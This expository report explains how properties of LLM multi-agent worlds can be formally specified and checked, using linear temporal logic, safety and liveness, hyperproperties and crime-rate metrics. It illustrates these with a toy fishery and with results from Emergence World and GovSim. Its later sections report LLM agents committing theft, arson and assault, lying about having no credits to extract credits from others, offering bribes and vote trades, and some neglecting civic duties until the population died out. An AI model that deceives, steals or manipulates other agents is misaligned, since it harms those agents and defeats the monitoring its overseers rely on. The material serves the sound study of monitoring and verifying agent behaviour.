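# Which properties of open-ended multi-agent environments can be formally specified

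## What is a formal specification?

A formal specification describes how a system must behave, in a language with exact grammar and meaning, so that a computer program can test the system against it. Computer scientists developed the idea for operating systems and other software that runs without a natural end, and engineers now use it for systems such as car controllers. Formal specification is harder for a multi-agent environment, which is a simulated or real world where many programs or people act on each other and on their shared surroundings. Researchers have recently filled such worlds with agents that run on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind AI chatbots). The people in charge want, for example, no agent to call the theft tool, the crime rate to stay low, and the shared resource not to collapse. This report is about which of these requirements can be stated exactly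 enough for a machine to check.

The wish about the theft tool is a condition on single actions, so a program can check it by searching a log. A crime rate or a depleted stock is a collective outcome, a fact about the population or its environment that results from many agents' actions, and no single agent's log entry contains it. We can sometimes write either kind of wish as a formula. Explaining how requires some definitions and a small example world.

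### A toy fishery

The small world comes from GovSim, a simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five LLM agents share a lake that supports up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, all the harvests happen at once, and the agents then talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses permanently.

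The toy version leaves out the talking and the threshold of 5. The stock is at most 100 tonnes, each agent harvests once a month, and whatever remains doubles by the next month up to the cap. One equation holds all of this, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) has it in a slightly more general form, with a cap that can shrink over time:

next stock = min(100, 2 × max(0, stock − total catch))

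The "max" covers months when the agents together try to take more than the lake holds, which leaves it empty. Without the threshold, the lake can recover unless it is empty.

### States, runs and properties

The usual mathematical model of a system comes from *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). It consists of the set of states the system can be in, a transition relation that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state. A state describes the system at one moment. In the fishery, it is the current stock and what each agent has caught so far. An action is something an agent does that helps move the system from one state to the next, such as agent 3 taking eight tonnes. The equation above gives the transition relation, and most states have many possible successors because the agents may choose different catches. Pnueli noted that the model fits programs, robots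 and even biological systems, as long as they change in discrete steps.

A run is one complete history of the system, as a sequence of states and actions. Formal texts also use the words "trace" and "execution", sometimes with slightly different meanings. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008), for example, uses "execution" only for the finite beginning of a run that an observer has seen so far. Theorists usually take runs to be infinite. Pnueli had in mind operating systems, which normally don't halt. A run that does stop can be made infinite by repeating its last state forever.

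A specification is built from basic predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about a state or an action, such as "agent 3 called the theft tool" or "the stock is below 20 tonnes". A run property is a condition, built from these predicates, that each run meets or fails on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. This requires two basic predicates, one true of file reads and one true of network writes. The property is the set of all runs in which no network write comes after a file read. A system satisfies a run property if every run it can produce is in the set. Conditions that no single run can settle are system properties, and Clarkson and Schneider's example is a bound on the mean response time over all runs.

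### Safety and liveness

Run properties can fail in different ways, which affects much of what a machine can do with them. A safety property says that some bad thing never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines it as a property for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying the property. "Agent 3 never calls the theft tool" is a safety property because the call happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later undoes it.

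A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning of a run can violate it, because every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. For example, "every complaint eventually gets a hearing" is a liveness property, since a complaint that has waited ten years may still get its hearing in the eleventh.

The continuations in both definitions can be any sequence of states, even one that the system's rules forbid. So "the lake is full again at some later time" counts as a liveness property even though an empty lake stays empty in the toy fishery. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Every complaint gets a hearing within thirty days" is a safety property because any violation can be observed by day thirty-one. Clarkson and Schneider likewise note that a limit on the longest response time in each run is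 a safety property.

Many ordinary requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "agent 3 does not fish before it has a licence, and it does get one" combines a safety property, the ban on early fishing, with a liveness property, the arrival of the licence. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let the safety part contain every run whose finite beginnings can each be continued to a run in P. Let the liveness part contain every run that is in P or outside the safety part. Every run in P belongs to both parts, and every run in both parts is in P. The liveness part is a liveness property because any finite beginning can be continued to a run in it. If some continuation is in P, that continuation is in the liveness part. If none is, every continuation is outside the safety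 part and therefore in the liveness part.

Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. To prove safety, one shows an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing until the good thing happens but cannot decrease forever.

### Always, eventually, until

English is a poor medium for any of this, and Pnueli's proposal was to borrow a logic of time from philosophy. The version that computer scientists use most, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". For basic predicates p and q, G p ("always p") is true if p holds now and in every later state. F p ("eventually p") is true if p holds now or in some later state. The formula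 p U q ("p until q") is true if q holds at some point and p holds at every state before it. With these the wish about theft, for agent 3, and the wish about complaints each take one line:

G ¬theft₃

G (complaint → F hearing)

The sign ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then", so the complaints formula reads "always, if there is a complaint, then eventually there is a hearing". "Always" and "eventually" can each be defined using the other and "not". Leslie Lamport gives an everyday example in his note on *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, where saying that it doesn't always rain means that it eventually stops raining.

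Telling an agent not to fish until it has a licence does not promise it a licence. But the formula ¬fish₃ U licence₃, where U is the "until" operator, requires that agent 3 eventually get one, so a run in which the agent waits forever without fishing violates it. The formula is exact but may not express what its writer meant.

The logic also does not supply the basic predicates. The writer has to define what counts as theft, and LTL is equally rigorous whether that definition is careful or careless. Any notation also leaves some run properties inexpressible, because there are uncountably many sets of runs and only countably many formulas, though this rarely matters in practice. Clarkson and Schneider conjecture that first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", cannot express the property satisfied only by a single run in which two states alternate in ever longer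 blocks.

### Five different jobs

Writing a formula, checking whether it holds and making it hold are separate tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) divides research on LLM agents into specification, verification and enforcement. For multi-agent environments, it helps to distinguish two kinds of verification, model checking and monitoring, and to add incentive design, which comes from economics.

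Specifying means turning what someone wants into a formula, and Dantas and colleagues regard it as the bottleneck in their survey. On one benchmark, LLMs translated plain English into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the intended meaning. More of them were grammatically valid, which is worrying because a checker will accept a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. These figures may change, since the survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, each resting on one or two studies in narrow domains.

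Model checking takes a mathematical model of the system and a formula, and tests exhaustively whether the model satisfies the formula. In the method that Leucker and Schallhart describe, the algorithm turns the negation of the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. It then combines the automaton with the model and looks for a run that both allow. If there is none, the property holds in every run of the model, though the real system may differ from the model. The method applies mainly to systems with finitely many states, and even these often have too many states to check. The toy fishery with a fixed number of agents and catches in whole tonnes is small enough if a state records only the stock and the current month's catches. There is no comparable model of a language model's reasoning, but an analyst can let each agent choose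 any catch and check which properties hold whatever the agents choose.

A runtime monitor does not need a model of the system. It reads one run as it unfolds and reports whether the property is satisfied, violated or still undecided, so it works on systems whose internals nobody can inspect. However, its findings cover only what has happened so far. After a hundred months without a theft, the correct verdict on "agent 3 never calls the theft tool" is still "undecided".

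Monitoring in this sense only detects violations, while enforcement prevents them by blocking or changing an action before it takes effect. For example, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes a simulated town where LLM agents run for days or weeks at a time and many tools work only in certain places. An agent can vote only at the town hall and file a complaint only at the police station. If it tries elsewhere, the software rejects the call "regardless of what the agent reasons or asserts".

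Incentives influence what agents choose to do without blocking any action. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome and payments. It is incentive compatible if, under stated assumptions, reporting truthfully is in each participant's own interest. In the fishery, a charge on catches above a quota might make overfishing unprofitable, at least for agents who care about the charge. If agents don't respond to it as the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the mathematics is correct. Piatti and colleagues also caution that such designs often assume a central coordinator, whereas human communities frequently develop their rules from the bottom up.

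### Easy to write, impossible to decide

A formal specification can be short even when no algorithm can check all specifications of its kind. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that agents may join or leave while they run. In one example, any number of trains may arrive at a railway tunnel that has room for only one. The specification fits on a line: for any two trains, always, if one is in the tunnel, it knows that the other is not. But the paper proves that checking such formulas is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every system and formula of this kind, whether the system satisfies the formula.

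Their argument uses the agents as a computer's memory. Each agent can store one unit of a counter, so the counter grows when agents join and shrinks when they leave, while the environment keeps track of the next instruction. The result is a lossy counter machine, an abstract computer whose counters may drop without warning, and theorists already knew that some questions about these machines have no general solution. The undecidability comes from the unlimited supply of agents rather than from temporal logic alone, since an algorithm can tell whether an LTL formula is true of every possible run, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Many particular cases may still be decidable, and Kouvaros and colleagues went on to identify a class of open systems for which checking always succeeds.

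The claim that a property "cannot be specified" is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody can write the property down. Often it means that the property can be written down, but either no algorithm can decide in general whether it holds, or it holds only if the agents behave as assumed, and better notation solves neither problem.

### Open and open-ended

Writers use the word "open" in different senses. Kouvaros and colleagues call a system open when its membership changes. Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, calls a system open when parties with competing interests built its agents and nobody can inspect their internal workings, so any agent may break the rules by accident or on purpose. The undecidability result depends only on changing membership. In the basic form of Kouvaros and colleagues' model, every agent is a copy of one template with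 a fixed list of actions, so a newcomer increases the number of agents without adding a new kind of behaviour.

An open-ended environment keeps generating new kinds of behaviour, tools or rules that its designers did not list. Emergence World starts with more than 120 tools, and an agent can write the code for another and put it to a vote. If 70% approve, every agent can use the tool. Akkil and colleagues point out that an agent there cannot, at the start of a run, list everything it might do. Whoever writes a specification has the same problem, because they can include basic predicates for the tools that exist on the first day but not for a tool that appears on the ninth. The toy fishery is neither open nor open-ended as it stands, because the same agents return every month and can only fish.

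## How does a rule for one agent differ from a claim about the whole population?

Suppose every agent in the toy fishery follows the rule of taking at most 10 tonnes a month. If five agents each take the full 10, they leave 50 of the lake's 100 tonnes, the stock doubles back to 100, and they can continue indefinitely. Now suppose a sixth agent joins and also takes 10 tonnes a month. After the first month's harvest, 40 tonnes remain, which double to 80. After the second, 20 remain, which double to 40. In the third month the six agents want 60 tonnes, so they take all 40 and empty the lake, although none of them has broken the rule.

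In LTL, the rule for agent i is G (catchᵢ ≤ 10), and the desired property of the lake is G (stock > 0). If the lake starts full, the rules for five agents together imply this property, but the rules for six do not. The proof for five agents uses an invariant: if a month starts with 100 tonnes and the agents take at most 50, the next month starts with 100 again.

Even with five agents, the guarantee holds only if every agent follows the rule every month. If one agent takes 15 tonnes in a single month and then returns to the rule, the five leave 45 tonnes and the next month starts at 90. If they all keep taking 10, the shortfall doubles every month. The stock at the start of each month falls from 90 tonnes to 80, 60 and then 20, and the next harvest empties the lake.

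A better rule would account for the state of the lake. Piatti and colleagues define a sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no lower than this month's. In the toy fishery it is half the stock. If each of n agents takes at most one nth of the threshold, the stock never falls, whatever n is. But agents can follow this rule only if they know the stock and how many others are fishing. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version of GovSim in which the researchers supply the missing knowledge by adding a sentence to the prompt, stating that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. Deriving local rules from a goal for the whole population is a separate research problem.

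### Safe alone, unsafe together

The six fishers obey their rule the whole time. Agents may also obey a rule when alone and break it in company, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that this can happen even when the rule only bans single actions. In that paper, a system is unsafe if any agent ever requests a program from a dangerous set. Safety in this sense is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even if each of its agents is safe alone. The proof uses two families of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, each safe alone on every input, such that αᵢ and βⱼ together are unsafe exactly when i = j. A tester could therefore run α₇ alone, or with β₃, and find nothing wrong, even though α₇ and β₇ together are unsafe.

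*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) similarly argues that the usual safety methods for LLMs, such as training on human feedback and moderating outputs, govern how one model responds to one input but not how several models behave together.

These results limit what testing agents separately can establish, but "no agent calls the theft tool" is still a condition on single actions. If every agent follows it when the others are present, no theft occurs. The lake is a harder case, because the six fishers would also pass a test of how each one behaves around the others.

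### Four versions of "the crime rate is low"

A low crime rate sounds like one claim about the population, but anyone who tries to write it as a formula has to choose among at least four:

| Version | Example | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a moving window | No 24 hours contain more than 5 crimes | Run property (safety) |
| Long-run average | The average over an endless run is at most 5 crimes a day | Run property (liveness) |
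| Expected rate | The long-run average, weighted by the probabilities of all runs, is at most 5 a day | System property |
| Probability of a bad run | The probability that a run averages more than 5 a day is at most 1% | System property |

The cap implies the other three claims, but none of them implies the cap. If no 24-hour period contains more than five crimes, then no run averages more than five a day, so the expected rate is at most five a day and the probability of a run with a higher average is zero.

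The cap is a safety property because the sixth crime within 24 hours violates it and no later event can undo the violation. *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (2014) describes a temporal logic with an operator that bounds how often an event occurs in the previous K units of time. Other operators bound the average or maximum number of events per hour over a longer period, such as the last ten hours. The choice matters because twenty thefts in one hour followed by nine quiet hours give a maximum of twenty an hour but an average of only two.

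A long-run average is a property of a single run, but no finite part of the run determines it. Even after ten years of daily arson, a long enough period without crime would bring the average crime rate arbitrarily close to zero. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about response times. An observer can reject the claim that the maximum response time is at most v as soon as one response takes longer, but can never reject the claim that the average is at most v or that it is at least v. A runtime monitor checking a long-run crime average would therefore report "undecided" forever.

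The average may also never settle on one value. A town might have one crime a day for 1 day, none for 2 days, one a day for 4 days, none for 8, and so on, with each period twice as long as the one before. Its running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds of a crime a day. If the rule allows at most half a crime a day, the town passes when the formula uses the lower end of the swing and fails when it uses the upper end, so the writer has to choose which end to use.

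The last two versions concern all runs together. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the difference between an expected value and a probability with a file server that gives a user a 20% chance of 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of 20 kB per second. The expected speed is 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 20 = 416 kB per second, which no user ever gets. A user who needs at least 1,500 kB per second cares about the probability of getting it, which is 20%. For crime, someone who runs many towns would care about the expected rate, while a resident of one town would care about the probability of a bad run. An expected rate of 5 crimes a day could mean that 1% of runs have 500 a day and the rest have none.

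Some system properties can be checked efficiently. Brázdil and colleagues study Markov decision processes, in which a controller picks an action and the next state follows at random with known probabilities. For finite models, they give polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether a controller can achieve given long-run averages, either in expectation or with a given probability. Nobody knows these probabilities for a town of language models, so researchers have to estimate them from repeated runs.

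### Conditions on a whole set of runs

Contracts for computer services often promise a mean response time, which is ambiguous in the same way. Clarkson and Schneider compare two such promises. The first is a mean below one second in each run. This is a run property, since every run has its own mean, and a system with a few very slow runs violates it. The second is a mean below one second over all runs, which the same system may still meet if the slow runs are rare. The second promise can't be checked from one run alone, because whether the delays in that run are acceptable depends on the delays in all the others.

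To handle such promises, Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. Each set is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system, so a system satisfies the hyperproperty if its own set of runs is one of them. To satisfy a run property P, a system only needs all of its runs to be in P.

Removing some of a system's runs cannot make it violate a run property that it satisfied before, but it can make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If a programmer restricts the program to always output the secret bit, every remaining run was already possible, but the program now leaks the secret. Similarly, a restriction on a town's agents that removed only low-crime runs would raise the mean crime rate over all runs.

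A requirement that mean response time over all runs be low also resembles liveness, and Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement hyperliveness. An observer who has seen finitely many runs, each up to some point, can't rule out a low mean, because the system may have another run with many quick responses.

A set of runs without probabilities is not enough to determine an expected rate. Suppose two towns each have at most one theft a day, independently of other days, with a probability of 1% in the first town and 99% in the second. Every sequence of days with and without a theft is possible in both towns, so their sets of runs are identical, but the expected rates are 0.01 and 0.99 thefts a day. Clarkson and Schneider's remark about "rare" slow runs also assumes some way of weighting runs. Their formula takes the mean of the set of all response times, but a set, read literally,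 contains each value only once, however often it occurs. They note separately that the mean of an infinite set needs its own definition and may not exist.

The usual remedy is to assign probabilities to the beginnings of runs. For each finite beginning, Brázdil and colleagues multiply the probabilities of its steps and assign the product to the set of all runs that start that way. In the first town, the runs that start with two quiet days have probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. These probabilities determine the probabilities of more complicated sets, including the set of runs whose average exceeds a threshold. Clarkson and Schneider show that their framework can include such systems if each state also records the probabilities of the next steps. The two towns then have different sets of runs.

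*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys a family of logics built on HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" and "there is a run" to linear temporal logic (LTL). A HyperLTL formula can require, for example, that any two runs with the same public input have the same public output. Model checking is decidable for finite systems, although each switch between "for all" and "there is" can exponentially increase the computation required. HyperLTL compares runs but does not average over them.

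Claims about probability require other logics. PCTL, an older probabilistic logic, can bound the chance that a theft ever occurs, but its formulas refer to only one run at a time. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) extends PCTL so that a formula can compare probabilities from different starting states. One could then require that a theft be no more likely in a town that starts with a newcomer than in one that starts without one. *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025) describes machines that assign a value to a set of runs, such as its worst or best case, or to a probability distribution over runs. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) replaces "for all runs" and "there is a run" with measures such as expectations, minima and maxima. A formula can therefore specify expected values, but a model must still supply the probabilities.

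### Dividing by a changing population

All four versions in the table count crimes per day. A rate per agent or per action has a denominator that changes as agents join, leave or die. Akkil and colleagues avoid this problem in Emergence World by measuring crime mainly as a running total of successful punches, thefts and arsons. They prefer totals to rates because totals keep bursts and plateaus visible. But a total can also stop rising because nobody is left to commit crimes, as happened in a world where all ten agents ran on the model Grok 4.1 Fast and died within four days.

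They also report violations per action, which can give a different result from the total count. In a world that mixed several models, the agents Flora and Mira committed similar numbers of violations, 114 and 102. But violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions and only 3.1% of Mira's, because Mira acted far more often. An agent could also lower its rate by taking more harmless actions.

A population can also satisfy some limits on its crime rate by dying out. Suppose ten agents commit 100 crimes in four days and then all die. The average is 25 crimes a day on the fourth day and 1 a day by the hundredth, and it keeps falling towards zero, so the town satisfies any long-run limit per day. If the rate is instead measured per agent-day, where one agent alive for one day counts as one, it stays at 2.5 forever. A daily rate per living agent is undefined once everyone is dead, because it requires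 division by zero. Requiring each day's crimes to be at most r times the number of living agents avoids the division, but an empty town satisfies this too, since zero is at most zero. Ruling out success by extinction requires a separate condition that the population never reaches zero.

Formulas can express proportions whose denominators grow during a run. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) adds a quantifier that counts how often something has been true so far. Its example policy is to deal only with sellers who received negative feedback on at most a quarter of their past transactions. One could similarly require that crimes never make up more than 1% of all actions so far. This is a safety property, unlike a limit on the long-run average. A single crime among the first 99 actions would violate it permanently, so a sensible version would begin after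 a grace period.

### Why collapse is easier to write

The collapse of a shared resource is a collective outcome, like a crime wave, but it can be defined by a simple condition on states. GovSim sets the threshold at 5 tonnes, so the requirement is G (stock ≥ 5), meaning that the stock never falls below 5 tonnes. This is a safety property with one basic predicate, and it needs no time window, denominator or probabilities.

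The number of agents a requirement concerns does not determine whether it can be checked on a single run. A claim about the whole population can be a run property of the simplest kind, while a claim about one agent can be a system property, such as "the probability that agent 3 ever steals is below 1%".

The measures that Piatti and colleagues use for GovSim describe the same subject at different levels. Survival time is the number of months the stock stays above 5 tonnes, so each run has its own value. Survival rate is the share of runs that last the full twelve months, which estimates a probability over runs. Over-usage is the share of single actions that exceed the sustainability threshold. As printed, the formula for over-usage compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. For the six fishers, that threshold is 50 tonnes in the first month, 40 in the second and 20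 in the third. No fisher takes more than 10 tonnes in a month, so the formula would give an over-usage of zero even though the group empties the lake.

The simple formula also ignores how much the agents catch. A lake that nobody fishes never collapses, but the agents get nothing from it. Piatti and colleagues therefore also measure efficiency, which compares the total catch with the most the lake could have sustained.

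### What follows from the rules alone

Some collective properties hold whatever the agents do, and others depend on their behaviour. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, divide the properties of electronic markets into four classes on this basis. In such a market, traders submit orders to buy or sell, and software matches the orders by fixed rules.

Core properties follow directly from the software's design. After it processes the relevant orders, every remaining buyer's offer is below every remaining seller's asking price. Every trade is also between the orders with the highest priority at that moment. Traders choose which orders to submit, but only the software matches them, so a proof can go through the software's steps and cover every possible sequence of orders without assuming anything about the traders' motives.

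A market's strategic properties depend on how traders exploit its rules. Many markets process orders one at a time as they arrive, so after news breaks, a fast trader can accept an outdated offer before its owner changes it. Traders call this sniping. A frequent batch auction instead collects orders over a short interval and processes them together, which reduces the advantage of speed. The rules specify the batching, but how much sniping remains depends on how traders respond.

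Market-quality properties, such as stability or a small gap between buying and selling prices, depend on the traders even more indirectly. Making sniping less profitable may narrow the gap, but only if the traders who post standing offers respond by offering better prices.

The fourth class consists of regularities that researchers find in historical data. For example, a large order moves the price roughly in proportion to the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves it about twice as far. The matching rules do not imply this pattern, and a market with the same rules but different traders might not show it.

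To prove anything in the last three classes, an analyst would have to add assumptions about the traders, and even simple traders produce a great many possible runs. Inverso and colleagues calculate that three agents with four actions each can interleave those actions in about 34,000 ways, and that four agents with five actions each can do so in about 11.7 billion.

The same division applies to the toy fishery. "The stock never exceeds 100 tonnes" is a core property, because the equation caps the stock whatever the agents do. "The lake never empties" is not, because the agents may take everything. The designer can make it a core property by programming the lake to reject any catch above 10 tonnes. The rules alone then guarantee that the lake never empties, provided it starts full and there are never more than five agents. If a sixth agent joins, the lake can be empty after three months even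 if every catch is within the limit.

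## What happened when crime and collapse were measured in worlds of AI agents?

A town's crime rate depends on what its agents choose to do, so researchers can't work it out from the rules alone and have to run the town and count crimes. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of Emergence World, each with ten agents and a planned length of 15 days. All five had the same map, roles, rules, tools and starting resources. In four, a single model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

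Each agent started with three credits, the town's currency, and needed credits to recharge its energy. An agent died if its energy ran out. Agents could steal credits or earn them by presenting their recent work to the others, who voted on grants. The prompt described theft as illegal and violence as criminal, but it also listed punching as a way to restore "influence", one of the needs each agent had to keep up. The researchers created this dilemma deliberately, and the crime figures show how each model's agents responded to it.

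| Model | Crimes | All classifier flags | Deceptions flagged | Deceptions confirmed | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 29 | 29 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 1,018 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 414 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 or 352 | 600 | 28 | 12 | 3 |

These figures come from one run per world, which the researchers chose as representative. They ran each configuration several times and found the same broad pattern, but do not report how much the numbers varied. A single run gives almost no information about a world's expected crime rate or its probability of a bad run. All six authors work for Emergence AI, which built the platform. They present the results as illustrations of what the platform can measure and make no statistical claims about which model is better.

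### Three totals for one town

Crime here means successful punches, thefts and arsons. Agents use a separate tool for each, and the software records whether each tool call succeeded, so a short program can count the crimes exactly.

Even so, the published counts for the mixed world differ. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, while Akkil and colleagues give 352 on the company's website. The two accounts probably describe the same runs, since both give 332 votes on 58 proposals in the Claude world, and neither explains the difference. The paper also has smaller discrepancies. The breakdown lists 28 arsons by the agent Flora, but an appendix lists 56. One violent act in the breakdown, by the agent Kade, was a call to a fourth tool, which intimidates other agents and is not on the list of crimes.

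The third total comes from a classifier. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds and flag any that looked like violence, theft, arson, deception or hoarding. It flagged 600 in the mixed world. The classifier's totals are higher partly because it also flagged failed attempts and actions that only mentioned a crime, such as an agent storing a memory of its own theft, so one theft could count several times. Akkil and colleagues do not use these flags to measure crime, but defining a violation as "any action a classifier flags" would give more than two and a half times as many violations as the breakdown lists.

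### Lies, bribes and hoards

An agent needs no special tool to lie, so a search of the tool calls cannot find deception. Akkil and colleagues count deception among the "soft violations", which they define as questionable acts that break no explicit rule, but elsewhere in the paper they list it among the explicit prohibitions. The constitution, prompt warnings and tool descriptions that they print forbid violence, theft and arson but do not mention deception. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that lied was breaking a rule.

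Deception was measured by comparing the actions that the classifier had flagged as deceptive with the platform's records. In the typical lie, an agent announced that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, and asked others to send it a credit, while the ledger showed that it still had some. Each agent's prompt displayed its current balance every turn, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The predicate "Agent 3 says it has no credits, and agent 3 has credits" is nearly as exact as one about theft, once someone has interpreted the agent's sentence.

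Only 12 of the 28 deception flags in the mixed world held up in this audit. Seven were wrong, in some cases because the classifier had labeled an agent's truthful report of a theft or an arson as a fabrication. The other nine concerned claims that the researchers could not check, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. Arguably, this boast could be shown to be false, because no tool in the town can alter the ledger.

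The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, 18. The researchers set aside another 11 flags from experiments in which agents openly planned to spread false claims. An agent that told the same lie to five others received five flags, and the 29 flags came from only about six episodes.

The number of confirmed deceptions is a lower limit, because the audit could remove false accusations but not find lies that the classifier missed. The classifier read the actions in batches of 50, with long texts cut off at 300 characters. When a batch failed to process, the software recorded all 50 actions as innocent.

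The amount of bribery and vote-buying depends on whether offers count or only completed deals. Agents in the Grok world offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five worlds, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no bribes.

Hoarding was also on the researchers' list of forbidden acts, but the classifier never flagged it in any world, and they conclude that it could not detect hoarding reliably. Its instructions defined hoarding as accumulating far more than one needs while others lack resources. Judging this requires knowing everyone's holdings over time, which a batch of 50 actions does not show. The ledger records each agent's balance, so a program could check a rule such as "no agent holds more than 20 credits while another has none". But someone would have to choose the threshold, because the town's rules don't give one.

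### Satisfaction by extinction

The GPT-5-mini world had two recorded crimes, and by the company's account all ten of its agents died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive. This is a real case of what we can call satisfaction by extinction, in which a population meets a limit on crime by dying out.

The condition G (alive ≥ 5) rules this out by requiring at least five agents to be alive at all times. Akkil and colleagues use nearly the same threshold in their written criteria, which count a world as collapsed if fewer than half of its original agents are still operating before the 15 days end. Three of the five worlds collapsed by that standard, including the mixed world, which finished with three agents. But the researchers chose the best-fitting label for each world by hand, and labelled only the Grok world "collapse". They labelled the GPT-5-mini world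 "dysfunction", although their definition of dysfunction requires an intact population. A program checking the formula would have found that all three worlds violated it.

Counting only forbidden acts also favours agents that do nothing. The town's constitution, which agents could amend, began with a duty to take part in votes and called silence a violation. The agents in the GPT-5-mini world never voted, even though proposals were waiting, so they broke the constitution while the crime count stayed near zero.

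Deaths also distort comparisons between violent worlds. The Gemini world had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok world, mainly because the Grok agents died sooner. The ten Gemini agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, and committed about 4.6 crimes per agent-day. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days. Ten agents can live at most 40 agent-days in that time, so their rate was at least 4.6 as well.

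In the mixed world, crime rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had developed some restraint. The company's website mentions a simpler possible explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died. Flora and Mira had committed 216 of the 237 violations in the breakdown, and Mira was removed from the town after casting the deciding vote for its own removal.

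### The same model among different neighbours

Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when every agent in their world ran on Grok, but in 0.4% in the mixed world. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. For GPT-5-mini it barely changed, from 0.4% to 0.5%, and for Claude it rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, and that safety is a property of the whole system as well as of the model.

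Grok showed the largest drop, but the mixed world changed its roles as well as its neighbours. Each world had the same ten characters with fixed roles, and Grok played all ten in its own world but only three in the mixed one. In the Grok world, the first day's fighting involved Anchor, whose role description recommended "physical confrontations", and Flora, whose role was to control the flow of resources. Gemini played both in the mixed world, so some of the drop may come from the roles that Grok no longer had. The researchers argue that the model matters more than the role, since the character Kade had a violation rate of 3.6% when Grok played it and 0.07% when Claude did, but this compares only one role in one pair of runs. Running the mixed world again with the models assigned to different characters would directly test whether roles explain part of the drop.

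The Claude result depends on very few events. The two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three, threatening Flora once and stealing from Flora twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. The company's website describes this as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers, but retaliation against Flora fits the record equally well. The cause may not matter for a specification, since "Claude agents never steal" held in the run of the Claude world but not in the run of the mixed world.

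### Collapse in GovSim and CIVA

Collapse of a shared resource is easier to define than crime, and researchers have measured it over many more runs. In GovSim, a resource collapses when its stock falls below 5 units. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen language models there in 2024, running each five times in each of three settings: a lake, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o prevented collapse for all twelve months in 53.3% of its runs, Claude-3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the models failed in every run. When the researchers added a selfish newcomer to an established group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

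These models are now old, and the percentages are imprecise. GPT-4o's 53.3% survival rate, for example, comes from eight successes in fifteen runs. If we treat the runs as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 30% to 75%.

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied population collapse in CIVA, a simulated community whose agents also ran on GPT-4o. Each day 25 agents choose among three factories, and the workers at a factory share its output equally. An agent needs about one unit of resources a day and leaves the population if it runs out. Agents can also give resources away or attack each other. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values from a list of ten that psychologists use to describe people.

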